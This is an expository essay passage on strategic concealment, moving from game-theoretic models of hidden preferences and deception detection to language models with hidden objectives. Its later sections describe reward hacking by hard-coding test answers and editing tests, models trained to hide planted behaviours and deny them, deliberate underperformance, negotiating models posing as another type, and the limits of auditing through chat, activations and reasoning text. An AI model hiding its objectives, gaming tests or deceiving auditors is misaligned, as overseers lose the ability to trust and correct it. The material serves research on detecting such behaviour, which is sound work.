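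Mutual information depends on the buyer's actual behavior, so it measures what a seller who knew her strategy could learn, not what a particular seller believes. When the buyer takes the apple, the naive seller concludes that it must be worth at least 1 to her, which rules out the truth. The suspicious seller's beliefs don't change. So the same walk to the apple is simulation for the naive seller and dissimulation for the suspicious one. To capture this difference, Alon and colleagues also measure how far each seller's beliefs move and how far the buyer's actual strategy departs from the one he expects.

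### Concealment without a reward for it

The objective that Alon and colleagues give the buyer contains only fruit, distance and money. She conceals her tastes because doing so lowers the price of the orange. Her objective has no deception term like the d that Liu and colleagues add to an agent's objective, and no belief-induced reward. An earlier method by Strouse and colleagues rewarded competing agents for reducing the mutual information between their actions and their intentions, but Alon and colleagues use mutual information only to measure the result.

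An investigator could test this by preventing the seller from using the information. If the seller had to fix both prices at 5 in advance, the buyer would go straight to the orange and end with 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, compared with 4 if she took the apple first. She takes the detour only when being observed has consequences, which shows that she takes it for concealment.

Alon and colleagues point out that theory of mind produces deception here only in combination with a conflict of interest. The designers built in both. They gave the buyer an accurate model of how the seller reasons, let her plan with it, and chose a game in which the seller uses what he learns against her. The result therefore does not mean that every agent that maximises reward will learn to conceal.

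Each further level also requires much more computation, because a player must solve the decision problems of all the players it imagines. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, ask when sophistication is worthwhile in an evolving population. In their model, sophistication lowers a player's payoff but gives it some chance of deceiving simpler players about its preferences and plans. The effective cost of deception is the reduction in payoff divided by the chance of success, so if an extra level lowers the payoff by 1 and deceives the simplest opponents half the time, the effective cost is 2. In games where players can punish cheats, an outcome that maximizes the players' total payoff survives only if a player would gain less than this effective cost by cheating.

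### An observer who knows the strategy

The levels could go on forever. One way to stop, from game theory, is to ask how much an agent can guarantee itself even if the observer knows its strategy. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this question in the early 1960s in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015). In their games, one of several payoff tables is picked at random, and only one player learns which. The two then play repeatedly using that table. The uninformed player sees the other's moves but not the payoffs, and whatever one player gains the other loses.

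Suppose a ticket inspector can fine people on only one of two railway lines, red or blue, and a fare dodger does not know which. Every morning each of them chooses a line. If they meet on the line where her fines are valid, she gains 1 and he loses 1; otherwise both get 0. Fines are billed at the end of the year, so he cannot learn from them, but he sees which line she takes.

| | He takes red | He takes blue |
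|---|---|---|
| Fines valid on red: she takes red | 1 | 0 |
| Fines valid on red: she takes blue | 0 | 0 |
| Fines valid on blue: she takes red | 0 | 0 |
| Fines valid on blue: she takes blue | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability he gives to red. If she ignores what she knows, meeting on red is worth p to her on average and meeting on blue is worth 1 − p. She then does best by taking red with probability 1 − p, which earns her an average of p(1 − p) whichever line he takes. When p is one half, she averages a quarter of a fine per day.

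If she took the right line every day, she might do better at first, but he would notice and switch to the other line, and she would get nothing from then on. Partial hints also leave her worse off. Suppose her choices depend on the truth just enough to move his probability to 1/4 or 3/4, each equally often. At either value she can average only 3/16, which is less than the 1/4 she averages by revealing nothing. The curve p(1 − p) is concave, so the average of any two points on it lies below the curve. Any hint therefore lowers her average, and she should never reveal anything. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) includes a similar example, in which the informed player has no incentive to reveal.

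The inspector keeps secret where her fines are valid, but she earns exactly the same as an inspector who doesn't know.

If the payments are reversed, she pays him 1 when they meet on the special line, and every 1 in the table becomes −1. If she hides what she knows, the best she can average is −p(1 − p), a loss of 1/4 per day when p = 1/2. She should instead reveal everything by taking the other line every morning. He soon works out which line is special, but she is never on it, so she loses nothing.

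### When to reveal a part

Some games reward an informed player for revealing only part of what she knows. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* uses the next example, in which the informed player chooses a row and the other player chooses a column. The numbers are the row player's gains, and the two tables are equally likely.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
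|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the row player reveals nothing, the column player can hold her to an average of 0 by choosing Right every time. If she reveals that they are playing by Table 1, he can hold her to 0 by choosing Middle. Suppose instead that she picks the top row with probability 3/4 in Table 1 and 1/4 in Table 2, picks the bottom row otherwise, and keeps to her choice for the whole game. When the column player sees the top row, he gives Table 1 a probability of 3/4. He then loses an average of 3 per round if he chooses Left, and 1 if he chooses Middle or Right. The same reasoning applies to the bottom row, so she averages at least 1 per round whatever he does, but his uncertainty about which table is in use falls from 1 bit to 0.81.

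The general rule covers all three cases. For each probability p, let u(p) be what the informed player could guarantee without using her information. The lowest concave curve that is nowhere below u is usually written cav u. By Aumann and Maschler's theorem, as stated in *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012), the value of the infinitely repeated game is the height of this curve at the starting probability.

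She can reach the curve because Bayes' rule lets her move the observer's probability to any set of values that average to p, and she then earns the corresponding average of u. Using her information gradually reveals it, so she cannot stay above the curve. In a game of n rounds she can average more than cav u, but the excess shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so a secret is worth most to her early on.

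| Game | If she reveals nothing | If she reveals everything | Best she can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector collects fines | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Inspector pays | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Two tables, three columns | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Repeated Games with Lack of Information and SR players* proves that the informed player does no better against a series of short-lived observers than against one who is as patient as she is, provided that each newcomer can see all the earlier moves. With other rules for adding up payoffs over time, the theorem holds only in part. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) shows that cav u is still the most the informed player can guarantee, but gives an example in which the observer cannot hold her to a corresponding limit.

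The observer in these games is much better informed than the naive one. The fare dodger knows both tables, the starting probability and the inspector's strategy. Because he knows all this, the inspector can conceal something from him only by behaving the same way whether or not it is true.

### When the observer cannot tell what privacy is worth

The fare dodger can work out from the tables how much secrecy is worth to the inspector. Another observer may face someone who values privacy for its own sake, without knowing how much. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) shows how little that observer can learn.

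In an example from Cummings and colleagues, Alice likes political blog a best but knows that somebody is monitoring her reading. The observer infers that she prefers whichever blog she reads to all the others on offer. She may therefore read b so that the observer thinks she prefers it. Cummings and colleagues model her as choosing between pairs, each consisting of a blog and the set of comparisons the observer would infer from her reading it.

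Cummings and colleagues make two assumptions about Alice that seem quite restrictive. She always prefers to reveal less, and her ranking of the blogs does not depend on what is revealed. Suppose she picks b over a, c over b, and a over c when offered each pair. No ordinary ranking fits these choices, because they form a cycle. But if she may also care about privacy, all six possible rankings of the three blogs fit. They prove that any set of choices is compatible with any ranking of the options, even if the observer designs the menus.

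The assumptions do not help because they never apply to a choice from a single menu. Picking b over a reveals that Alice prefers b to a, and picking a reveals the opposite. Neither choice reveals less than the other, so a desire to reveal less does not favour either. Her underlying ranking determines her choice between two packages only when they reveal the same thing, and these two do not.

The result depends on what Alice thinks the observer will infer, not on how clever he is. He still cannot narrow down her ranking at higher levels of reasoning, where Alice may worry that circular choices will show that she has something to hide and may want to conceal her wish for privacy too. Cummings and colleagues suggest that this gives monitors a reason to hide that they are watching.

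To learn anything, an observer has to assume more about what privacy is worth to her. Cummings and colleagues propose an additive model, in which choosing x is worth

u(x) − Σ v(x, y)

where u(x) is the value of x itself, and v(x, y) is what it costs her to reveal that she prefers x to y. The sum runs over every rejected option y. Some patterns of choice contradict this model. Suppose adding blog Y to the menu makes Alice switch from Z to X. Revealing that she prefers Z to Y must then cost her more than revealing that she prefers X to Y. If adding Y also makes her switch from W to Z in another menu, and from X to W in a third, the three costs would each have to be larger than the next in a circle, which is impossible.

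An observer can learn still more if he knows a limit on how much the agent minds disclosure. Suppose a poacher sees the ranger choose the west over the east, and knows that she would give up at most 2 units of value to avoid any single disclosure. He can conclude that the east is worth at most 2 units more to her than the west. The theorem therefore shows that choices alone prove nothing about a person who might care about privacy, but an observer with some idea of how much she cares can still learn from them.

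### Detecting deception without understanding it

An observer can sometimes protect itself without knowing what the agent wants. In the level model used in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy*, by Alon and colleagues, a player at level k can only imagine opponents below its own level, so it cannot work out what a more sophisticated opponent is doing. It can still notice that the behaviour doesn't fit any opponent it can imagine.

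They test this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in tenths. If the receiver accepts, each takes their share. Otherwise, both get nothing. The level-0 receiver believes the sender is one of two kinds. A random sender makes every offer equally often and ignores rejections. A threshold sender starts near 0 and raises its offers after rejections until it reaches its limit. The receiver should therefore keep rejecting a threshold sender's low offers, but accept whatever a random sender offers.

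A sender at level 1 exploits this by pretending to be random. It makes a fairly high first offer, which a threshold sender would almost never do, and then offers very little. A random sender is as likely to produce that sequence as any other of the same length, so a receiver who follows Bayes' rule has no reason to change his mind. On average, the sender keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expects, depending on its threshold.

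The proposed defence, ℵ-IPOMDP, adds an anomaly detector to an interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP), in which the agent is uncertain about other agents as well as its surroundings. The Hebrew letter aleph stands for opponents outside the receiver's model. After each round, the detector runs two tests for every type of sender the receiver can imagine.

1. It simulates many sequences of offers from that type and compresses them with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. A long run of identical offers compresses far more than a random sequence, so a pretender who repeats itself stands out.
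2. It compares the receiver's total reward so far with the totals in the simulations.

The second test would easily catch a crude pretender. Twelve random offers add up to 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. A sender who makes one offer of 0.4 and eleven of 0.1 offers a total of 1.5, about four standard deviations below the average.

If a type fails either test, the detector excludes it for the rest of the game. Once it has excluded every type, the receiver stops relying on his beliefs and retaliates by rejecting all further offers. This costs him money too, but the threat deters a sender who can foresee it. The receiver needs no experience of earlier deceptions, unlike an observer who learns from past journeys.

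The level-1 senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and pay out more. At one pair of settings, the defence cut the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. But a more equal split could still leave the receiver poorer. At some settings, he earned less than half of what he would have without the defence, because the sender's offers eventually set off the detector and ended the trade.

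Stricter settings also cause false alarms. Taken literally, the published rule for the reward test requires the total to lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals at the setting of 0.3, which produced the 40 per cent reduction. A sender who is truly random would fall outside that range about 60 per cent of the time at any one check, and the exclusion is permanent. Alon and colleagues confirm that strict settings reduce the receiver's reward from random senders, and they find no combination of settings that works best against every kind of sender.

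The other test uses the game with two tables and three columns. A level-1 row player who knows that Table 1 is in use starts with the bottom row, as an honest player would in Table 2. This fools the level-0 column player, who chooses Left and loses 4 points. The average gap between the players' rewards was 7 points, and the largest possible in a round is 8. A level-2 column player recognises the bluff and chooses Right, so the row player loses 2 points per round. She cannot model a level-2 opponent, so without the detector she attributes his choices to chance.

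With the detector, she notices that no level-0 player would keep choosing Right. She retaliates by playing the row with the best worst case, which in Table 1 is the top row, the same row an honest player would choose. The column player switches to Middle, and both get 0. The defence saves her 2 points per round but reveals her secret completely. Partial revelation would have earned her an average of at least 1 against any opponent, including one at level 2.

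### The cost of false suspicion

An observer who expects deception can misread an opponent who isn't deceiving anyone. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) studies this in the same ultimatum game. The receiver is at level 2 and assumes that the sender is at level 1 and may be pretending to be random.

This suspicion helps the receiver against a level-1 sender. The receiver recognises the sender's trick and protects itself partly by concealing its own reward function. A receiver that would accept any offer rejects low ones, as if it would accept nothing below 0.35, and the sender often raises its offers.

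The level-2 receiver takes about five rounds to be convinced that a random sender is random, compared with two for the level-0 receiver. This delay does little harm. The level-2 receiver makes a more harmful mistake with a simple threshold sender, which opens with an offer of 0. It expects a deceiver to open with something between 0.1 and 0.4, so it concludes that the sender must be random. It then accepts most offers, because a random sender would not respond to rejection. But a threshold sender raises its offers only when the receiver rejects them. The level-2 receiver never tries rejecting offers to get higher ones, so it never sees the evidence that would correct its belief. The level-0 receiver, with its simpler view of the sender, rejects the low offers and gets better ones.

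Suspicion also depends on how orderly the receiver expects other players to be. When Alon and colleagues made all the non-random players much more erratic, the level-2 receiver stopped seeing a random sender's offers as a deliberate trick and attributed them to a careless level-1 sender. They suggest that paranoia may involve a similar habit of reading too much strategy into simple behaviour. Their evidence comes only from simulated players, and they leave tests on people to future work. Liu and colleagues' forewarned participants, who misjudged even the honest agent early in its journey, may have made the same kind of mistake.

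Much of the damage comes from the rule that a level-2 player assumes every opponent is at level 1. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (Alon et al.) proposes letting players consider every level below their own. In the ultimatum game, a receiver who thought both simple threshold senders and deceivers were possible could tell them apart from the first offer. An offer of 0 is typical of a threshold sender and very unlikely from a deceiver, so the receiver would know to reject it and wait for a better one.

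## Language models with hidden objectives

The agents described so far conceal their rewards because a designer asked them to or built a game that rewards concealment. A language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, might conceal an aim that nobody gave it. *AI Deception* calls the first kind of deception programmed and the second emergent, and counts deceptive reinforcement learning as programmed. According to the paper, emergent deception can begin when a model learns to imitate misleading habits in its training text, or when it can earn reward by misleading whoever scores it. In the most serious case, the model comes to pursue an aim its developers did not intend, and behaves well in training so that they will not correct it.

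Researchers often plant an aim in a model and see whether the model hides it spontaneously. They can also plant the concealment. Finding a planted aim shows that a search method can work, but it is not evidence that models form such aims by themselves.

### Training reward, acted-on objective and stated objective

Suppose a company trains a model to write programs. After each attempt, the training software runs the program on a few tests, gives it a training reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't, and adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely.

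One task is to sort any list of numbers, and its tests use three particular lists. A program that sorts will score 1, and so will one that stores the three sorted lists and prints the right one. We therefore can't tell from the training reward whether a model is trying to write working programs or to pass tests. If the model later stores answers whenever a task is too hard, passing tests better describes its acted-on objective, the aim that explains what it does. If it tells the customer that it always tries to write working programs, that stated objective is false.

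Better tests would remove this fault, but a model can also learn the wrong objective from a sound reward if something else correlated with the reward throughout training. *AI Deception* compares the first problem to a student who copies homework because it earns a good mark, and the second to a student who has come to want top marks for their own sake and cheats in the final exam.

The code of Liu and colleagues' agents reveals what they pursue, but the coding model's training software would reveal only the training reward.

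### Whether there is a reward function to hide

Researchers disagree about whether a trained network has anything like a reward function. Sceptics point out that the training reward is a number used to adjust the network. Nobody computes it when the coding model works for a customer, and the network need not contain any representation of it. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, since one can always award 1 point for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. Finding a reward that the network maximises therefore doesn't show that the network is pursuing it. A sceptic would say that the model has many habits, which different prompts bring out, and no single aim behind them.

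The best reply is that we should attribute an objective to a model only if doing so helps predict its behaviour in situations that training did not cover. Suppose the company moves the tests to another folder. If the model searches for them, and edits them when it cannot pass, then the short description "it is trying to pass the tests" has predicted two new actions. The stone's reward function predicts nothing. *AI Deception* cites cases in which trained systems remained competent in unfamiliar settings but pursued the wrong goal. A stronger hypothesis, mesa-optimisation, holds that training can produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Behaviour alone can't establish this, but an observer may not need to know whether it is true to predict what a model will do.

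Even if a model has an objective in this weaker sense, the objective may belong to a role the model plays. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant named PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They first trained half of these models on 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. This training alone produced the behaviour when a prompt told the model that it was PRISM-4, although it involved only imitating text, with no reward for the behaviour.

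The same networks sometimes revealed in another role what they concealed as the assistant. One model praised everything that researchers from the company Anthropic showed it and treated other people normally. When an investigator had it write the user's side of a conversation, it made up users who said they worked for Anthropic. The ranger has the same reward function wherever she stands, but these networks' concealment seems to depend on which character they are writing.

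### How the observer's task changes

An observer of the poacher has only two waterholes to consider. Someone who audits a language model has no such list of possible aims, and Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of an explanation that the auditor has not thought of. The model can also deny having an aim, or say nothing about it, while its actions continue to serve that aim.

In other ways the auditor is better placed than the poacher. He can put the model in any situation he likes, ask it the same question a thousand times, and start each conversation with no record of his earlier questions. He may also be able to read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

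### Searching for planted behaviours

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal that it did so. They then asked teams of human auditors, who did not know the objective, to find it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams succeeded. This shows that an audit can find a planted objective, but with only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 19 to 99 per cent. A team also cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. In a later auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only converse with the models could not identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

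*AuditBench* replaces the teams with a program that can repeat the search. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours resemble objectives, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or trying to make users emotionally attached, while others are closer to habits, such as growing more excitable as a conversation goes on. The models often admitted to their behaviour when asked, so they were trained further not to. The concealment was therefore planted along with the behaviour, and the early admissions suggest that a model trained to have a hidden behaviour does not automatically conceal it.

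The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if a separate model judged any of the guesses correct. The investigator audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| What the investigator could use | Successful audits |
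|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and continuations of text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Chat, and messages the model writes as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, and answers whose first words the investigator's tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and records of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, and answers after an adjustment to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

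In the second, third and fourth rows, another model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the investigator. Without those prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat, at about 35 per cent. The investigator never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without this help.

Much of the difficulty comes from the investigator not having a list of candidates. If it had known the 14 behaviours and picked ten at random, it would have been right 71 per cent of the time, more often than with any of the tools. Ten guesses are also generous, because an auditor who considers ten explanations equally likely still has 3.3 bits of uncertainty and would need further tests before acting on any of them.

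Some behaviours were easy to find because the models displayed them constantly. For example, a model that flatters people keeps doing so even if it denies it. With chat alone, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. It succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts on one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation, which showed its scepticism only when discussing specific laws.

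How the researchers planted a behaviour also affected how often the tools found it. Text continuation found 87 per cent of the behaviours in models that had learned them from documents and had the milder training against confession. It had an advantage with these models, because asking them to continue a document prompts them to reproduce the kind of text that planted the behaviour. It would not have this advantage with an objective that arose spontaneously, since there would be no such documents. Behaviours were hardest to find in models that had learned them from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. For these models, the average success rate across tools was 22 per cent, and no tool improved on chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

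### What the activations add

An auditor needs a tool to interpret a language model's activations because they are unlabeled, unlike the Q-functions that Liu and colleagues' agents store. *AuditBench* includes sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often name, and activation oracles, models trained to describe activations in words.

Tools that look inside the model helped with some models. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 out of 16, and activation oracles raised it to 14. But two tools that did not look inside the model reached 15. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while developing their tools, so the tools may work better on it than on other models.

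For models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. For models with the stronger training, the tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat.

An investigator can have the evidence and still miss the explanation. One model, given a programming problem it could not solve, wrote the expected test answers into its program and presented the program as a complete solution. The investigator saw a feature in the model's activations for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The adjustment meant to make models honest also misled the investigator, because it often made them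 admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator then spent its time on those.

It is hard to say how these success rates would carry over to spontaneous concealment. Brief training on a single behaviour leaves traces in a network that are unusually easy to read, so an objective that emerged gradually over long training could be harder to find. But it could also be easier to find if the model had not learned to deny it. The results also come from a small investigator auditing mainly one model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools.

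### Buyers who know their own demand

Researchers can give a model a secret in a bargaining experiment without training it to hide anything. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller 30, and the buyer can resell it for 60. Demand averages either 80 units or 40. The buyer knows which, while the seller initially assigns each a probability of one half.

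This setup is much closer to the formal models than an audit is. The seller knows both of the buyer's possible payoff functions and has to infer which one is real. The objective is planted, since the buyer is instructed to maximise its own payoff. It is not instructed to conceal its demand, so any concealment is the model's own choice of tactic. However, the prompt describes the buyer's knowledge as a "private advantage" and calls for a public message separate from the private reasoning, which might suggest concealment.

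A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend to have low demand, because the seller may then ask for less. Liang and Xu had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the buyers' turns in their main set of negotiations, in which each model bargained against a copy of itself. The table gives the average share of a buyer's turns that received each label. The labels in the first two rows are based on the message and the private reasoning together, and those in the last two come from a separate labelling of the messages.

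| Label | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Poses as the other type | 13.8% | 1.3% |
| Tries to convey its true type | 21.9% | 64.7% |
| Message misrepresents its type | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Message withholds its type | 47.8% | 46.5% |

Buyers withheld their type far more often than they lied about it, and buyers with high and low demand withheld it about equally often. If these percentages were the likelihoods for a single message, a seller who saw a message that withheld the buyer's type would raise the probability of high demand only from 50 to 51 per cent. The messages therefore concealed the buyers' demand well. But when buyers made the first offer, those with high demand asked for an average of 77.8 units and those with low demand asked for 41.6, so a seller could largely infer demand from the quantity alone.

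A likely reason they did not hide the quantity as well is that a smaller order leaves less to divide. With high demand, an order of 80 units gives the two sides about 2,160 to divide. With low demand, an order of 40 gives them about 960. Suppose a high-demand buyer poses as a low-demand one and orders 40. It will sell all 40 units and take in about 240 more in revenue than the seller expects. If s is the buyer's share of what the seller believes they are dividing, the buyer gets 960s + 240 by posing and 2,160s by being open, so posing is better only when s is below 0.2.

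In the bargaining theory that Liang and Xu use as a benchmark, a very impatient buyer facing a patient seller gets a share of about 13 per cent, so the buyer could gain by posing as more patient. Buyers played by the models got 40 per cent in that situation. This calculation ignores losses from delay and assumes the same share in both cases, but it suggests that openness about quantity was often the better policy, which makes the models' candour weak evidence of honesty.

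*AI Deception* proposes treating a false signal as strategic if it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful, recurs reliably, and changes what the receiver does. The difference between high-demand and low-demand buyers fits the first condition, but the effect of patience does not. In theory, high-demand buyers should pose as low-demand buyers more often when they are impatient, yet the labelled rate fell from 17.8 per cent when both sides were patient to 9.2 per cent when the buyer was very impatient.

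The buyers' messages also do not appear to have gained them much. When Liang and Xu removed messages and allowed only numerical offers, the buyers' average share rose slightly, from 53.5 to 54.8 per cent. Sellers lost their messages too, so this does not isolate the effect of concealment, but the result would be surprising if buyers had been profiting greatly from their messages.

More capable models received the posing label more often. The rate was 11.1 per cent of turns for the providers' flagship models and 4.5 per cent for the weakest group. Better models may conceal more, but they may also explain their tactics more clearly, which would make the tactics easier for another model to label.

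### Reasoning text as evidence

The posing label is based on both the buyer's message and its private reasoning, so it is only as reliable as that reasoning. Liang and Xu's response format puts the public offer before the private reasoning. A language model writes its answer in order, so the reasoning may be an explanation of an offer it has already made. Most of the models in the study can also reason before they begin their answer, and the explanation they write later may not match that earlier reasoning.

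The same problem affects Liang and Xu's most striking figure. Their labelling model marked 56.5 per cent of 13,023 turns by buyers and sellers as combining a public appeal to fairness with purely self-interested private reasoning. They call these labels exploratory because no human annotators validated them, and do not offer them as rates of intentional deception. A self-interested negotiator can also propose a deal that is fair.

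*AI Deception*, a survey of research up to 2025, reaches a similar view. It describes studies that treat reasoning text as a record of what a model believes and intends, but says it is uncertain whether the text shows genuine intention. Models sometimes give reasons that do not match their answers, and some commercial products show only part of the reasoning. The survey also warns that monitoring can encourage models to deceive the monitor.

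Reasoning text can still help an auditor judge whether a model has a hidden objective. How much it helps depends on how often models with and without one would write the same thing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. He expects such a model to mention the objective in its reasoning 40 per cent of the time, and 2 per cent of other models to write something that looks like a mention. If he finds a mention, his estimate rises to 69 per cent. If he finds none, it falls only to about 6 per cent. If models with hidden objectives mention them just 5 per cent of the time, finding no mention lowers his estimate only to 9.7 per cent.
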